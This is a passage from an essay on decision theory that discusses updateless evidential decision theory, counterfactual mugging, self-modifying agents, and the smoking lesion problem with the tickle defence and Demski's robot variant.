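DiGiovanni defends evidentialists who update by SIA or by SSA with the widest reference class. He thinks neither sure losses nor double counting is a decisive objection.

If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, then according to EDT she should commit to taking only the Sunday bet, because she has nothing to update on yet and can see that the two bets together lose money. If she can't commit, she never has a choice between taking both bets and taking one, because the Sunday bet is already in place when she wakes and she can only decide whether to take the new one. The new bet is good by her credences at that point, and DiGiovanni sees no reason why a bet she can no longer change should make her refuse it.

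One might ask in what sense she believes in SIA if she would commit herself to acting as though she didn't. DiGiovanni replies that EDT ranks only the acts available to her. If she has already committed herself, she has nothing left to decide on Monday, and if she hasn't, she uses her beliefs in the normal way. He accepts that someone could hold, as a basic principle, that choices should always be best by some prior credences, but he doesn't hold it himself. If the coin landed tails, the world in which it landed heads doesn't exist, and he sees no reason to give that world any weight in the choice.

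He also denies that the calculator bettor makes a mistake when she multiplies 99 by 99. She learns from the display how likely X is, and infers from her correlation with the copies how much her choice achieves if X is true. These are separate facts, and an agent should take account of both. One of his readers compared this to mixing purple paint by adding the red both before and after the blue. On that view, SIA and EDT are alternative ways of allowing for the extra copies, and using both counts them twice. DiGiovanni answers that SIA is a rule for forming beliefs and EDT a rule for choosing acts. The reader's comparison fits the table of odds well, but only if the aim is to match the best prior policy, and DiGiovanni rejects that aim.

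His best argument is about what beliefs are for. Updating by SIA gives the "wrong" odds to an altruistic evidentialist and the right ones to a causalist. If agents should choose their belief rule by the bets it leads to, then someone who changed her mind about EDT, or became more selfish, would also have to change her credence in X, even though her altruism has no bearing on the remainder of a square number. An agent who was unsure which decision theory is correct would be in an even stranger position.

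He adds that the update rules have a justification of their own. To conditionalize on "I observe e", an agent needs the probability of that evidence in each world. Suppose that if she exists in w, she is equally likely to be any of its observers. Then

P(I observe e | w) = P(I exist | w) × n(e, w)/n(w).

If she was guaranteed to exist in every world with observers, this is the factor for SSA with the widest reference class. If her chance of existing was proportional to the number of observers, n(w) cancels out and the factor is the one for SIA. A defender of minimal SSA will say that she was bound to be the person she is and so could not have been any of the other observers. DiGiovanni grants that this view has some merit, and one of his critics objects that he gives no argument for the alternative.

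His defence seems successful against the claim that Dutch books refute SIA, but it does less to justify the evidentialist's choices. On Sunday, an evidentialist who uses SIA and can't commit herself knows that she will accept the waking bet. By her Sunday credences that bet is worth −$3.50, so she would pay up to $3.50 to stop anyone from offering it, just as the homeowner would pay up to $990 to stop the letters. Skipping the Sunday bet wouldn't help her, since it is worth $1.50 and only reduces the loss. DiGiovanni's point about beliefs also allows the agent with the calculator to keep her credence of 0.99 in X and still turn down odds of 1,000 to 1, if she chooses by a rule that doesn't use that credence. He notes that under updateless EDT her choices are the same whichever of these belief rules she follows.

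## Updateless choice and its costs

Updateless EDT keeps the evidential formula but applies it to policies, using the credences that the agent held before she observed anything. A policy π assigns an act π(e) to each possible observation e. Its news value is

V(π) = Σ P(e | π) × V(π & e), summing over the observations e,

where V(π & e) is the expected utility conditional on her having the policy π and observing e. She picks the policy with the highest value and then does whatever it prescribes for what she sees. An updating evidentialist who has observed e compares V(A & e) for the acts open to her and ignores the rest of the sum.

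Usually this makes no difference. Suppose her policy is no evidence about what she will observe, and the outcome after each observation depends only on what she does then. Then V(π) = Σ P(e) × V(π(e) & e), and she maximizes it by choosing the best act for each observation separately, just as an updating evidentialist does. In the horse race with the weather report, both back horse A if they hear of rain and horse B if they hear of sun.

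The theories can disagree if either condition fails. In Transparent Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy is evidence about whether she will see a full box, and in XOR Blackmail it is evidence about whether she will get a letter. In the calculator bet, the other condition fails. If the agent's calculator displays "false", she still gains or loses from the bets of the copies who saw "true", so what her policy prescribes for one display still matters after she sees the other. In all three cases, updateless EDT recommends the policy that looked best before the agent observed anything.

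### Why the agent needs both changes

Updateless EDT makes two changes to ordinary EDT. The agent chooses a policy instead of an act, and she evaluates it without conditioning on her observation. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain why neither change is enough alone. A mechanised causal graph is a diagram of what influences what, with an extra node for the rule that governs each event.

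In the graph for Transparent Newcomb's problem, the agent's payoff depends on her act and on what is in the box. Her decision rule influences her act directly and influences the contents through the forecast. The contents also influence her act, because she sees them. Conditioning on the contents closes the route from her rule to her payoff through the forecast, because once she takes a full box as given, her rule provides no further evidence about whether it is full.

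If she chooses a rule but conditions on seeing a full box, her choice can bear on her payoff only through her act, so she prefers a rule that takes both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent using updated credences would behave differently if she chose a rule rather than an act, so they prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

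Suppose she makes only the other change and chooses an act by the credences she had before looking. She then has to pick the same act whatever she observes. In the horse race she would place no bet even after hearing that it will rain, which would cost her an average of 25 cents. To use what she sees and also take account of what her rule indicates about the forecast, she has to choose a rule by the earlier credences.

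The choice between updating and not updating is separate from the choice between evidential and causal formulas. MacDermott and colleagues combine them as follows, where the last column is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent with identical source code:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
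| Updating CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional decision theory | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box even when the box is opaque, because the forecast is an effect of the agent's decision rule, and the theory evaluates rules by their effects. It still defects against the twin, because the agent's rule doesn't cause the twin's. Functional decision theory cooperates because it treats the twin's rule as a logical consequence of the agent's, but nobody has yet explained how an agent could discover such logical effects by observation and experiment. Updateless EDT needs only correlations, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory.

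### Learning, binding and resolve

An updateless agent's observations change her beliefs in the normal way, but they don't change how much weight she gives to each possibility when she compares policies. If she sees a coin land tails, for example, she is certain that it landed tails. If someone then offers her a bet on how it landed, she will stake everything she has on tails, just as an updating agent would. This is because a policy of betting on tails after seeing tails wins money if the coin lands tails and changes nothing if it lands heads.

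An updateless agent leaves the extra $1,000 even though she could take it and keep it. She does this without binding herself, for example through a contract that removes her reason to take the money by fining her for it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent who acts as she would ideally have committed herself to act gets the same results without needing a chance to commit.

Resolute choice, a term used by Edward McClennen, comes closer. A resolute agent adopts a plan and then carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would choose differently when starting afresh. But she must have actually made a plan, whereas an updateless agent does what she would have planned even if she never thought about it. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, from 2010, doesn't require an actual plan either. It requires an agent to do her part in whichever strategy is best by her initial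 credences. Meacham excludes policies that would make the predictor wrong, such as one-boxing only when the box is empty.

### Free information regains its value

An updating evidentialist pays to avoid looking into the opaque box because she knows what she will do if she looks. An updateless evidentialist can look and ignore what she sees, so free information can't hurt her, and the proof of this is shorter than Good's.

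1. Assume that looking doesn't itself alter the prediction. More exactly, each state is as probable given that she looks and does A whatever she sees as it is given that she does A without looking. Assume also that knowing the state doesn't change how much she values the outcome.
2. It follows that V(look & always A) = V(no look & A) for every act A.
3. Let B be the best act without looking. "Always B" is one of the policies available to her if she looks.
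4. The best of those policies is therefore worth at least V(look & always B), which equals V(no look & B).

The proof doesn't average over observations, so it doesn't matter that their probabilities depend on her policy. Here, Savage's remark that a person is free to ignore an observation does support the conclusion people expect it to support.

In Viewcomb, she would therefore pay nothing to keep the box shut. She can even gain $10 on average by looking if the predictor is 99% accurate and considers only what she would do on seeing a full box, because she can then take the extra $1,000 when the box is empty.

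Schwarz's two cases show how much depends on the assumption in step 1. In Middle Knowledge, an updateless evidentialist can read the unreliable note about where the psychologist put the dollar and still take the box she would have taken without it, so reading it does her no harm. But in Rain, the predictor filled the boxes according to whether he expected her to look out of the window. Looking is bad news whatever policy she follows afterwards, so she keeps the curtains closed. That seems reasonable, because the predictor has penalized looking.

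She must also be sure that she will carry out her policy. If she suspects that seeing a million dollars will make her go back to updating, she has the same reason as before to avoid seeing it.

### Treating a whole policy as evidence

An agent can use her entire policy as evidence and still update on what she sees. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes two ways to extend EDT to an agent who alternates between acting and observing. In the action-evidential version, she predicts the next observation from the past and her next act, while in the policy-evidential version she uses the past and everything she plans to do for the rest of her life. Both versions allow only time-consistent plans, whose every step will still look best to her when she reaches it.

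They apply both versions to a form of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look in the box and the predictor is 99% accurate. In their model, looking is not by itself evidence about what is in the box.

| Plan | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then always one-box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then always two-box | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
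| Don't look, one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Neither kind of evidentialist looks inside the boxes before choosing. For the policy-evidential agent, looking and then one-boxing is as good as one-boxing without looking. But she rejects the plan to look because it isn't time-consistent, since she would take both boxes once she had looked. If she dropped the requirement of time consistency and carried out the plan that was best at the start, she would be following updateless EDT.

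Dropping it creates a technical problem, though. Everitt and colleagues ask whether a policy-evidential agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rained. They answer that she couldn't, because she wouldn't carry out the plan when it did rain. An updateless agent needs a different answer. Suppose that rain has probability 1/2, that there is a 1% chance she would stand on her head if it rained, and that her plan asks nothing of her if it stays dry. The probability of rain, given that her acts fit the plan, is

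(0.5 × 0.01)/(0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.0099.

So a plan to stand on her head in the rain would look like a way to keep dry. But having a policy should mean being disposed to follow it, not just that her acts will turn out to fit it, which they do automatically on every dry day. In the graphs of MacDermott and colleagues, a policy is a separate variable. Nothing connects this policy to the weather, so P(rain | π) is still 1/2.

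The same problem affects the case where the two sequential theories disagree. Half the population carries a parasite that makes them ill, at a cost of 10, and inclines them to stroke kittens. A doctor can cure it for a fee of 4. An infected agent who skips the doctor has a 20% chance of meeting a kitten, while a healthy agent is certain to meet one. An agent who meets a kitten strokes it with probability 0.8 if infected and 0.2 if healthy.

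The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so she goes. The policy-evidential agent plans not to stroke a kitten and takes this as a sign of health, so she values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and stays at home. But the −3.5 depends on an idle second act that the model gives to people who have already fallen ill, which has a 50% chance of fitting the plan. Without that act, she would value skipping the doctor at about −5.1 and would go. If we instead treat her policy as a disposition, 20% of people who wouldn't stroke a kitten have the parasite, so skipping the doctor is worth −2. She then stays at home, and this result doesn't depend on the idle act.

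### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov devised the case that puts the most pressure on updateless choice. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, provided that he predicts she would have paid him $100 on tails. If it lands tails, he asks her for $100. He explains all this to her after the coin has landed tails, and she is certain that she will never play again. If the predictor never errs,

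V(policy of paying) = 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

V(policy of refusing) = $0

Once she knows that the coin landed tails, however,

V(pay & tails) = −$100

V(refuse & tails) = $0

She should pay according to updateless EDT and refuse according to updating EDT. If the predictor's forecasts are right with probability r, the policy of paying is worth $5,000 × r − $50 and the policy of refusing is worth $5,000 × (1 − r), so paying is the better policy even with an imperfect predictor, as long as r is above 0.505.

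The coin lands tails with probability 1/2 whatever her policy is. The theories give different verdicts because what she would do on tails affects what she gets on heads. This makes paying the mugger harder to accept than one-boxing in the transparent case, where someone who leaves the $1,000 beside a full box has the million that her disposition probably earned her. If she pays the mugger, she gets nothing in return, and she knows this when she pays.

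### For and against paying

If the agent knew about the game before the toss, she would spend up to $4,950 on a device that forced her to pay. The device would only make her hand over $100, which she can do without it. It would be strange if a gain of nearly $5,000 depended on whether a shop happened to sell such devices, and an agent who can pay without one has a skill that is useful in other situations too.

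A defender of updating can reply that a theory isn't to blame for losses that occur only because the agent can't bind herself. Meacham rejects this defence. It would also excuse causalists' losses in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, since a causalist who could bind herself before the forecast would commit to taking one box. An evidentialist who uses it therefore has trouble objecting that causalists end up poorer.

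Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* argues against choosing by policies in this way. Its target is functional decision theory, but several of the objections also apply to updateless EDT. Suppose someone can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer approaches only people he predicts will pay, and his predictions are extremely reliable but not perfect. According to Schwarz, she should obviously pay. If she were the sort of person who refuses, she would probably not be facing blackmail, but she already is and can no longer avoid it.

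Updateless EDT refuses less often than this suggests. If the blackmailer's error rate is x and ruin costs $R, a policy of paying has an expected cost of (1 − x) × $1 and a policy of refusing has an expected cost of x × $R. At 99% accuracy, refusing is better only if ruin costs less than $99. If ruin costs $1,000,000, refusing is better only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million cases. But when a blackmailer that reliable does make a mistake, the theory still implies that his victim should accept ruin to save a dollar.

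Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also questions the claim that agents who refuse do better. Among people facing blackmail, those who pay do much better. Refusers do better only if we count the blackmail they never face. That comparison would interest an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build, but Schwarz thinks a theory is better tested by how it does across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. The engineer could also build an agent with a strong sense of pride, who would rather be ruined than submit and so will refuse blackmail under CDT. Changing what the agent wants gets most of the practical benefits without changing the theory of rational choice.

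This doesn't help much with the mugging. An agent who cared about honouring agreements she would have made could pay under any theory, but the example stipulates that the agent cares only about money. She has to decide whether to consider a $10,000 prize in a possibility she knows is not actual. DiGiovanni, who defended updating in the bets on self-location, sees no reason to. A supporter of paying thinks that the possibility deserved half the weight in judging the policy before the toss, and that seeing tails doesn't change which policy was best. Both sides agree that a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 and that paying after tails loses $100, so calculation won't settle the disagreement.

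### Which earlier credences?

Someone persuaded to pay still has to say which credences to use in judging policies. We calculated the $4,950 using credences that included the rules of the game but left out the result of the toss. The agent may never have had such credences, since the predictor explained the rules only after the coin had landed. They are therefore "earlier" only in the sense that she forms them by removing part of what she now knows.

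The answer depends on how much of her knowledge she removes. Suppose she removes her knowledge of which predictor she would meet, and her remaining credences make two kinds equally likely. One is the mugger. The other never asks for money, but tosses a coin and on heads gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the mugger. A policy of paying the mugger is then worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and refusing is worth 0.5 × $5,000 = $2,500. She should therefore refuse, even though she knows that the predictor she has met is the mugger.

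The results are stranger if she sets aside even the fact that she exists. Schwarz describes someone who is certain that having children would make her life miserable. Her father probably followed the same theory when he faced the same choice. Suppose she values a happy life at 100, a miserable one at 20 and not existing at 0, and her father's choice matches her policy with probability 0.9. By credences that leave open whether she exists, having children is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 and not having them is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. So she makes herself miserable to secure an existence she already has. If her credences include the fact that she exists, this argument for having children fails. Schwarz's case is again about functional decision theory, but an updateless evidentialist faces the same calculation unless she can justify keeping her own existence in her credences.

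*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* considers a mugging that repeats. The agent pays the $100, and a week later the predictor returns with the same offer, based on the same coin toss. She still uses her credences from before the toss, which make heads and tails equally likely, so the new offer is as good as the old one and she pays again. After a year of weekly visits, she has paid $5,200 over one toss that she knew all along had landed tails. Each payment was part of a policy worth $4,950, but few people would keep paying for long. An open-minded updateless agent can at least revise her earlier credences when she thinks of possibilities she had overlooked.

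### How a bad prior lasts

Updateless agents respond to evidence in most situations, so inaccurate initial credences need not lead them to choose badly. If an agent discovers that the mugger is a fraud who never pays anyone, she can refuse him, because her policy can treat frauds and honest predictors differently. But she may choose badly if her initial credences imply that she will be rewarded for ignoring the evidence that would correct them.

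Imagine a child who is 90% confident that a god will reward anyone who would go on fasting even after losing her faith. The reward is worth 1,000 to her, and a lifetime of fasting is worth −10. The policy of fasting whatever she learns is therefore worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 10 = 890 by the child's credences. She grows up and becomes certain that there is no god. An updating agent would stop fasting. An updateless agent who uses the child's credences would go on, and no further evidence would make her stop, because those credences favor fasting even after she loses her faith.

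An updateless agent could use later and better credences, but any line between the facts she knew "earlier" and those she has learned since looks arbitrary, and errors on the earlier side will last. The same problem arises in mathematics. Suppose the mugger uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin, asking for $100 if it is odd and rewarding those who would have paid if it is even. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit has reason to commit to paying. For that reason to still apply after she calculates it, she has to choose by credences that treat a false mathematical statement as possibly true, and she may then keep following a bad policy because of an earlier mistake in arithmetic.

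She has to trade the benefits of responding to new information against the benefits of a policy that doesn't respond to it. She can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. Either that decision depends on what she has learned, in which case she is updating again, or she settled it in advance, when she knew less about which facts would be useful. The proof about free information doesn't remove the trade-off either, because it uses the earlier credences to calculate the value of looking. If those are badly wrong, the policy they favour can have very little expected value by more accurate credences.

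The trade-off is particularly awkward when updateless agents meet each other. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other, and winning is worth 10, yielding 0 and a crash −100. Each starts out 95% confident that the other will yield, so driving straight whatever happens has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 for each of them. An updating driver, who waits to see what the other does, can yield to avoid a crash, but an opponent who foresees this can safely drive straight at her. Both drivers therefore have a reason to commit themselves before learning anything about the other, and if both do, they crash.

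A more theoretical worry is that updateless choice may also weaken the case for maximizing expected utility. According to many arguments for doing so, an agent who doesn't will make inconsistent choices, such as accepting a set of bets that is sure to lose. But an agent who chooses one policy for her whole life makes only one choice, so it isn't clear what that choice could be inconsistent with. She can still maximize expected utility, but she may need a different reason to do so.

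Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 but has since become less confident in it. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* presents the approach more as a source of new problems than as an advance, and expresses doubt about whether it is on the right track. One problem concerns values that refer to oneself. An agent who is about to be one of two copies may want both to do well, since she could turn out to be either. Once she knows which copy she is, she may care only about that one. To follow the earlier policy, she has to keep her earlier values as well as her earlier credences.

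### Would an updating evidentialist change herself?

An updating evidentialist who knows about the mugging in advance will want to become someone who pays. *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* argues that this answers the complaint that EDT is inconsistent over time. An agent who can modify herself, such as an AI that can rewrite its own code, should expect to face many such problems, and one of her first acts should be to commit to good policies for all of them. The essay suggests that the result might be equivalent to an updateless agent, so her designers could start with ordinary EDT and let her make these commitments herself.

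It wouldn't be quite equivalent. She evaluates the change by the credences that she has when she makes it. If she already knows that a particular coin landed tails, becoming someone who pays for that coin is worth −$100 to her, so she will exclude it. Which predictions the change covers therefore depends on what she knows at the time, and a causalist would draw the line elsewhere:

| When she can change herself | Would a causalist change? | Would an evidentialist change? |
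|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor makes his forecast | Yes | Yes |
| After the forecast, before she learns the result | No | Yes, if changing is evidence of a good forecast |
| After she learns the result | No | No |

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, evidentialists don't need to commit in advance. Everitt and colleagues offer their agents a contract that costs $300,000 and fines the signer $2,000 for taking both boxes. A causalist signs if the predictor hasn't yet made his forecast, because she expects $700,000 from signing and then taking one box, compared with $501,000 from refusing the contract and taking both. Evidentialists don't sign, because they would take one box anyway and expect $990,000 without the contract. They need a commitment only when they will see something before they choose, as in the transparent version or the mugging.

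An evidentialist who changes herself also faces some of the disadvantages of being updateless. If she does it when she knows very little, she may permanently commit to policies based on poor credences. If she waits, she will know more, but she will also have seen more coins land, and she will refuse to pay for any that came up tails. She can use everything she knows to decide when to change, which is an advantage over an agent who has to reason from credences that nobody ever held. But she may still choose a bad moment, particularly if she is new to the world and can rewrite herself immediately.

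Her willingness to replace her decision rule doesn't show that the rule is wrong. Schwarz and other causalists accept that people can benefit from becoming irrational, and an updating evidentialist can say the same about becoming someone who pays muggers. She can think it rational to make the change before the coin lands, and rational to keep her $100 if she didn't make it in time. Most people can't change their decision rule so precisely, but they can make promises and form habits, and she has a reason to make paying a habit before a predictor tells her how his coin landed.

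## The smoking lesion: an objection that does not depend on updating

Updateless choice can help an evidentialist only if she has observed something she can ignore. In the smoking lesion problem, she observes nothing before she chooses, so if EDT recommends the wrong choice there, updating isn't the cause.

Imagine that smoking is harmless, and that smokers get cancer more often only because a genetic lesion causes cancer and also inclines people to smoke. (Real smoking does cause cancer. The reference entry *Smoking Lesion* calls the problem needlessly confusing and recommends an equivalent one about toxoplasmosis.) An agent gets cancer exactly when she has the lesion. Cancer is worth −1,000 to her and smoking is worth 10. Her credence that she has the lesion is 0.9 given that she smokes and 0.1 given that she abstains, so

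V(smoke) = 0.9 × (−990) + 0.1 × 10 = −890

V(abstain) = 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 0 = −100

EDT therefore recommends abstaining, and would do so whenever smoking raised her credence in the lesion by more than 0.01. On the causal formula, smoking is better by 10 whatever her credence in the lesion is, because smoking doesn't cause the lesion.

The sums have the same form as in Newcomb's problem, yet many people who would take one box think that abstaining is silly. One reason is that evidentialists can't argue here that they end up richer than causalists. Newcomb's predictor responds to how people will choose, but a lesion doesn't. If 1,000 evidentialists all abstain, 1,000 causalists all smoke, and half of each group has the lesion, the evidentialists average −500 and the causalists −490.

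In those two groups, though, abstaining isn't evidence of health. The AI researcher Abram Demski argues in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* that the classic problem is ill-posed for this reason. It assumes that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke, which can't be true of people who reliably follow EDT if EDT tells them all to abstain. The credences of 0.9 and 0.1 must be based on people who choose in some other way, and it isn't obvious why an evidentialist should apply them to herself. We could stipulate that they apply to her, as we did with the predictor's accuracy, but then we would need to explain how the lesion influences her choice.

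### The tickle defence

The natural account is that the lesion makes people crave cigarettes. Imagine a survey of 960 people with these results:

| | Smokers with the lesion | Abstainers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Craving | 432 of 450 (96%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| No craving | 0 of 30 (0%) | 0 of 430 (0%) |
| Everyone | 432 of 480 (90%) | 48 of 480 (10%) |

The bottom row gives the original credences. But anyone can tell whether she has a craving, and in each of the other rows smoking makes no difference to the risk. If the agent notices a craving, smoking is worth 0.96 × (−1,000) + 10 = −950 and abstaining is worth −960. If she notices none, smoking is worth 10 and abstaining is worth 0. So according to EDT, she should smoke in both cases. This argument is called the tickle defence, the "tickle" being the craving.

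This case looks uncomfortably like Viewcomb, where looking in the box would lead her to the choice she had wanted to avoid. She wants to abstain, based on the bottom row, but she can foresee that she will smoke if she checks for a craving, whatever she finds. Half of the people surveyed have the lesion, so checking and then smoking has an expected value of 0.5 × (−1,000) + 10 = −490. That seems much worse than the −100 she can expect if she abstains without checking.

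But she could never have expected −100. That figure depends on the fact that most abstainers abstain because they have no craving. She would be abstaining because of a calculation that she would have made with or without a craving, so her abstaining would not be evidence of health, and its expected value would be −500. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor can forecast the calculation itself, so someone who reasons her way to one-boxing can still expect a million. Checking for a craving corrects the evidentialist's estimate and leads her to agree with the causalist, and she loses nothing by checking.

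Ellery Eells generalized the defence in 1982. A common cause can influence a choice without producing a noticeable feeling, but Eells thought it could affect a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) sets out the argument as follows. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires (Eells's "metatickle"), C the lesion and A the act of smoking.

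1. The lesion affects her act only through T, so P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
2. She knows her own beliefs and desires, so P(T) = 1, and therefore P(A | C) = P(A | not-C).
3. Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so P(C | A) = P(C | not-A).

Her act is then no evidence about the lesion, and the evidential and causal formulas give the same weights.

If Newcomb's predictor bases his forecast on the agent's beliefs and desires, the same argument implies that she should take both boxes, as Eells intended. An evidentialist who wants to smoke and also take one box has to explain why her self-knowledge removes the correlation in the smoking case but not in Newcomb's problem. She might say that the predictor knows something about how she decides that she can't find out by introspection, or that he has already completed a calculation that she is still doing. Neither explanation plausibly applies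 to a lesion that works through cravings.

### Limits of self-knowledge

Lewis granted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also guide people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are before they act. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, as used by agents who can supply the inputs. Causalists also depend on inputs that people can get wrong, such as judgements about what causes what. According to Huttegger, an agent whose act remains evidence after she has fully examined herself doesn't act with "integrity", because she believes that something besides her beliefs, desires and endorsed decision rule influences her choice. Comparing the best versions of the theories seems fair, but it doesn't help a smoker who can't tell whether she has a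 craving.

Even an agent who can examine herself may stop too soon. Skyrms considered what happens if her act stops being evidence of the lesion only as she becomes certain of what she will do. For illustration, let c be her credence that she will smoke, and let the difference between P(lesion | smoke) and P(lesion | abstain) be 3.2 × c × (1 − c). When c is 0.5, the difference is 0.8, so abstaining looks much better and c falls. As c falls, so does the difference, and when c reaches about 0.003, the difference is about 0.01 and the two acts are equally good. She stops there, 99.7% sure that she will abstain, without having reached the causalist's verdict. In Huttegger's model, she reaches that verdict because she keeps examining herself even when the acts tie, and any further fall in the difference makes smoking better.

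Khan shows that this repair doesn't make EDT agree with CDT in general. In Death in Damascus, Tereza learns in Damascus that Death is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and she will die if she is where Death expects her to be. Surviving is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1. If Death predicts her choice with 99% accuracy, staying has a news value of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and fleeing has a news value of 0.01 × 9 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.9, so an evidentialist who doesn't reflect further will stay. A causalist wavers, because the more confident she is that she will stay, the better fleeing looks. On one account she settles where the two acts tie. (Khan puts her probability of fleeing there at 0.474, but with these payoffs and 99% accuracy it is about 0.449.)

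Suppose Tereza examines herself as Huttegger proposes. Let a be her credence that Death will be in Aleppo given that she stays, and f her credence that he will be there given that she flees. Staying is worth 10a and fleeing is worth 9 − 10f, so they tie when a + f = 0.9. As she reflects, a and f move towards each other. If they move by equal amounts, which Khan considers plausible, their sum never changes. Tereza starts with a = 0.01 and f = 0.99, which sum to 1, so she ends with 0.5 for each and is certain to stay. Had the sum started below 0.9, she would have ended up certain to flee. She can reach the causalist's tie only if the sum starts at exactly 0.9 or her credences shift at exactly the right rates.

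In the smoking case, the acts tie when the difference between the two conditional credences is 0.01. Self-knowledge reduces that difference to zero, so she ends up smoking wherever she starts. The tickle defence therefore works against the smoking lesion even if Khan is right about Damascus. Khan's result counts against the more ambitious claim that EDT and CDT are the same theory for anyone who knows herself well enough. It isn't obvious that an evidentialist should want to match the causalist in Damascus, since the causalist's answer there does little to recommend CDT.

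### Doing nothing

The tickle defence is one way of conditioning on a confounder, a variable that accounts for a misleading correlation. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that conditioning on confounders can't capture everything we know about causes. Vassend's main example is abstract, but a thermostat has the same structure. The weather is equally likely to be cold or mild, and the room is comfortable only if the heating is on when it is cold and off when it is mild. The thermostat sets the heating correctly 90% of the time. Someone who forces the heating on or off is right only 50% of the time.

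Leaving the thermostat alone doesn't seem to affect the probability that the room will be comfortable, while interfering with it seems to lower that probability. Vassend translates these claims into conditional credences and shows that they conflict. Suppose the agent's credence in a comfortable room is 0.9 if she leaves the thermostat alone and 0.5 if she interferes, and she is 20% likely to interfere. By the tower rule, her present credence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Leaving the thermostat alone raises it to 0.9, which contradicts the first claim. There is no confounder to condition on. The conflict disappears if she is certain to leave the thermostat alone, because her present credence is then already 0.9. A causalist can avoid the problem by taking the undisturbed thermostat as the baseline.

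EDT still recommends leaving the thermostat alone, since 0.9 is more than 0.5. Vassend accepts that an evidentialist can reach the right verdict by dropping the claim that doing nothing makes no difference, but thinks this has a drawback, because people often lack exact probabilities and reason from the two claims instead. The drawback seems small, because the evidentialist can judge without exact probabilities that the room is more likely to be comfortable if she leaves the thermostat alone than if she meddles with it.

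Vassend's other point, which matters more for the smoking case, is that an evidentialist who may use any causal reasoning to set her conditional credences can always copy the causalist's answer, which leaves little to dispute. The tickle defence comes close to this. To know that the craving removes the correlation, the smoker has to believe that the lesion affects her choice only through the craving, which is a causal belief. She can reply that causal beliefs are evidence like any others, and that causation still does not appear in her formula. But this position is more modest than that of evidentialists who hoped to do without causation altogether.

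### What a policy reveals about the lesion

Suppose the agent follows updateless EDT and chooses a policy before she checks for a craving. If the lesion affects only the craving, her policy is not evidence about whether she has the lesion, so P(lesion | π) is 0.5 for every policy π. A policy of always smoking is worth −490, never smoking is worth −500, and smoking in just one of the two cases is worth about −495. Updateless EDT therefore recommends smoking, as updating EDT does once she has checked.

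If the lesion also affects which policy she chooses, the correlation returns. Suppose her credence that she has the lesion is 0.9 given any policy that involves smoking and 0.1 given a policy of never smoking. Always smoking is then worth −890 and never smoking is worth −100, so according to updateless EDT she should abstain.

An updateless evidentialist should abstain even if a scan shows her that she has the lesion, because she still evaluates policies by her credences from before the scan. She gives up a pleasure worth 10 although she knows that she is going to get cancer anyway. An updating evidentialist who sees the same scan compares −990 for smoking with −1,000 for abstaining, and smokes. In XOR Blackmail, updating led the evidentialist to pay for good news, and choosing a policy prevented this. In this version of the smoking lesion, she gives up the pleasure for good news because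 she chooses a policy, and updating would prevent it.

It is unclear whether a lesion could influence a policy in this way. Eells thought that a rational person could ignore the possibility that a common cause had changed her decision rule, because her training and everything else that made her rational would overwhelm the common cause's influence. But a policy also depends on what the agent wants, and Demski uses this to build a case in which the correlation remains.

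### Robots that don't know what they want

Demski was sympathetic to the idea that updateless EDT can handle every case that seems to need causal reasoning, and looked for a counterexample. The resulting "steelman" (the strongest version of an argument) describes a case where CDT succeeds and updateless EDT apparently fails.

A factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. All of them value their own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and no other robots. The robots know all this but not which kind they are. Each robot has one component that holds its beliefs, which don't include its own utilities. Another component uses those beliefs and the robot's utilities to calculate what to do. The robot can't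 observe this calculation, so it can't learn which kind it is from a craving.

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover, if the hunter destroys it | −90 | −100 |
| Smoke-lover, if the hunter spares it | 10 | 0 |
| Other robot, if the hunter destroys it | −101 | −100 |
| Other robot, if the hunter spares it | −1 | 0 |

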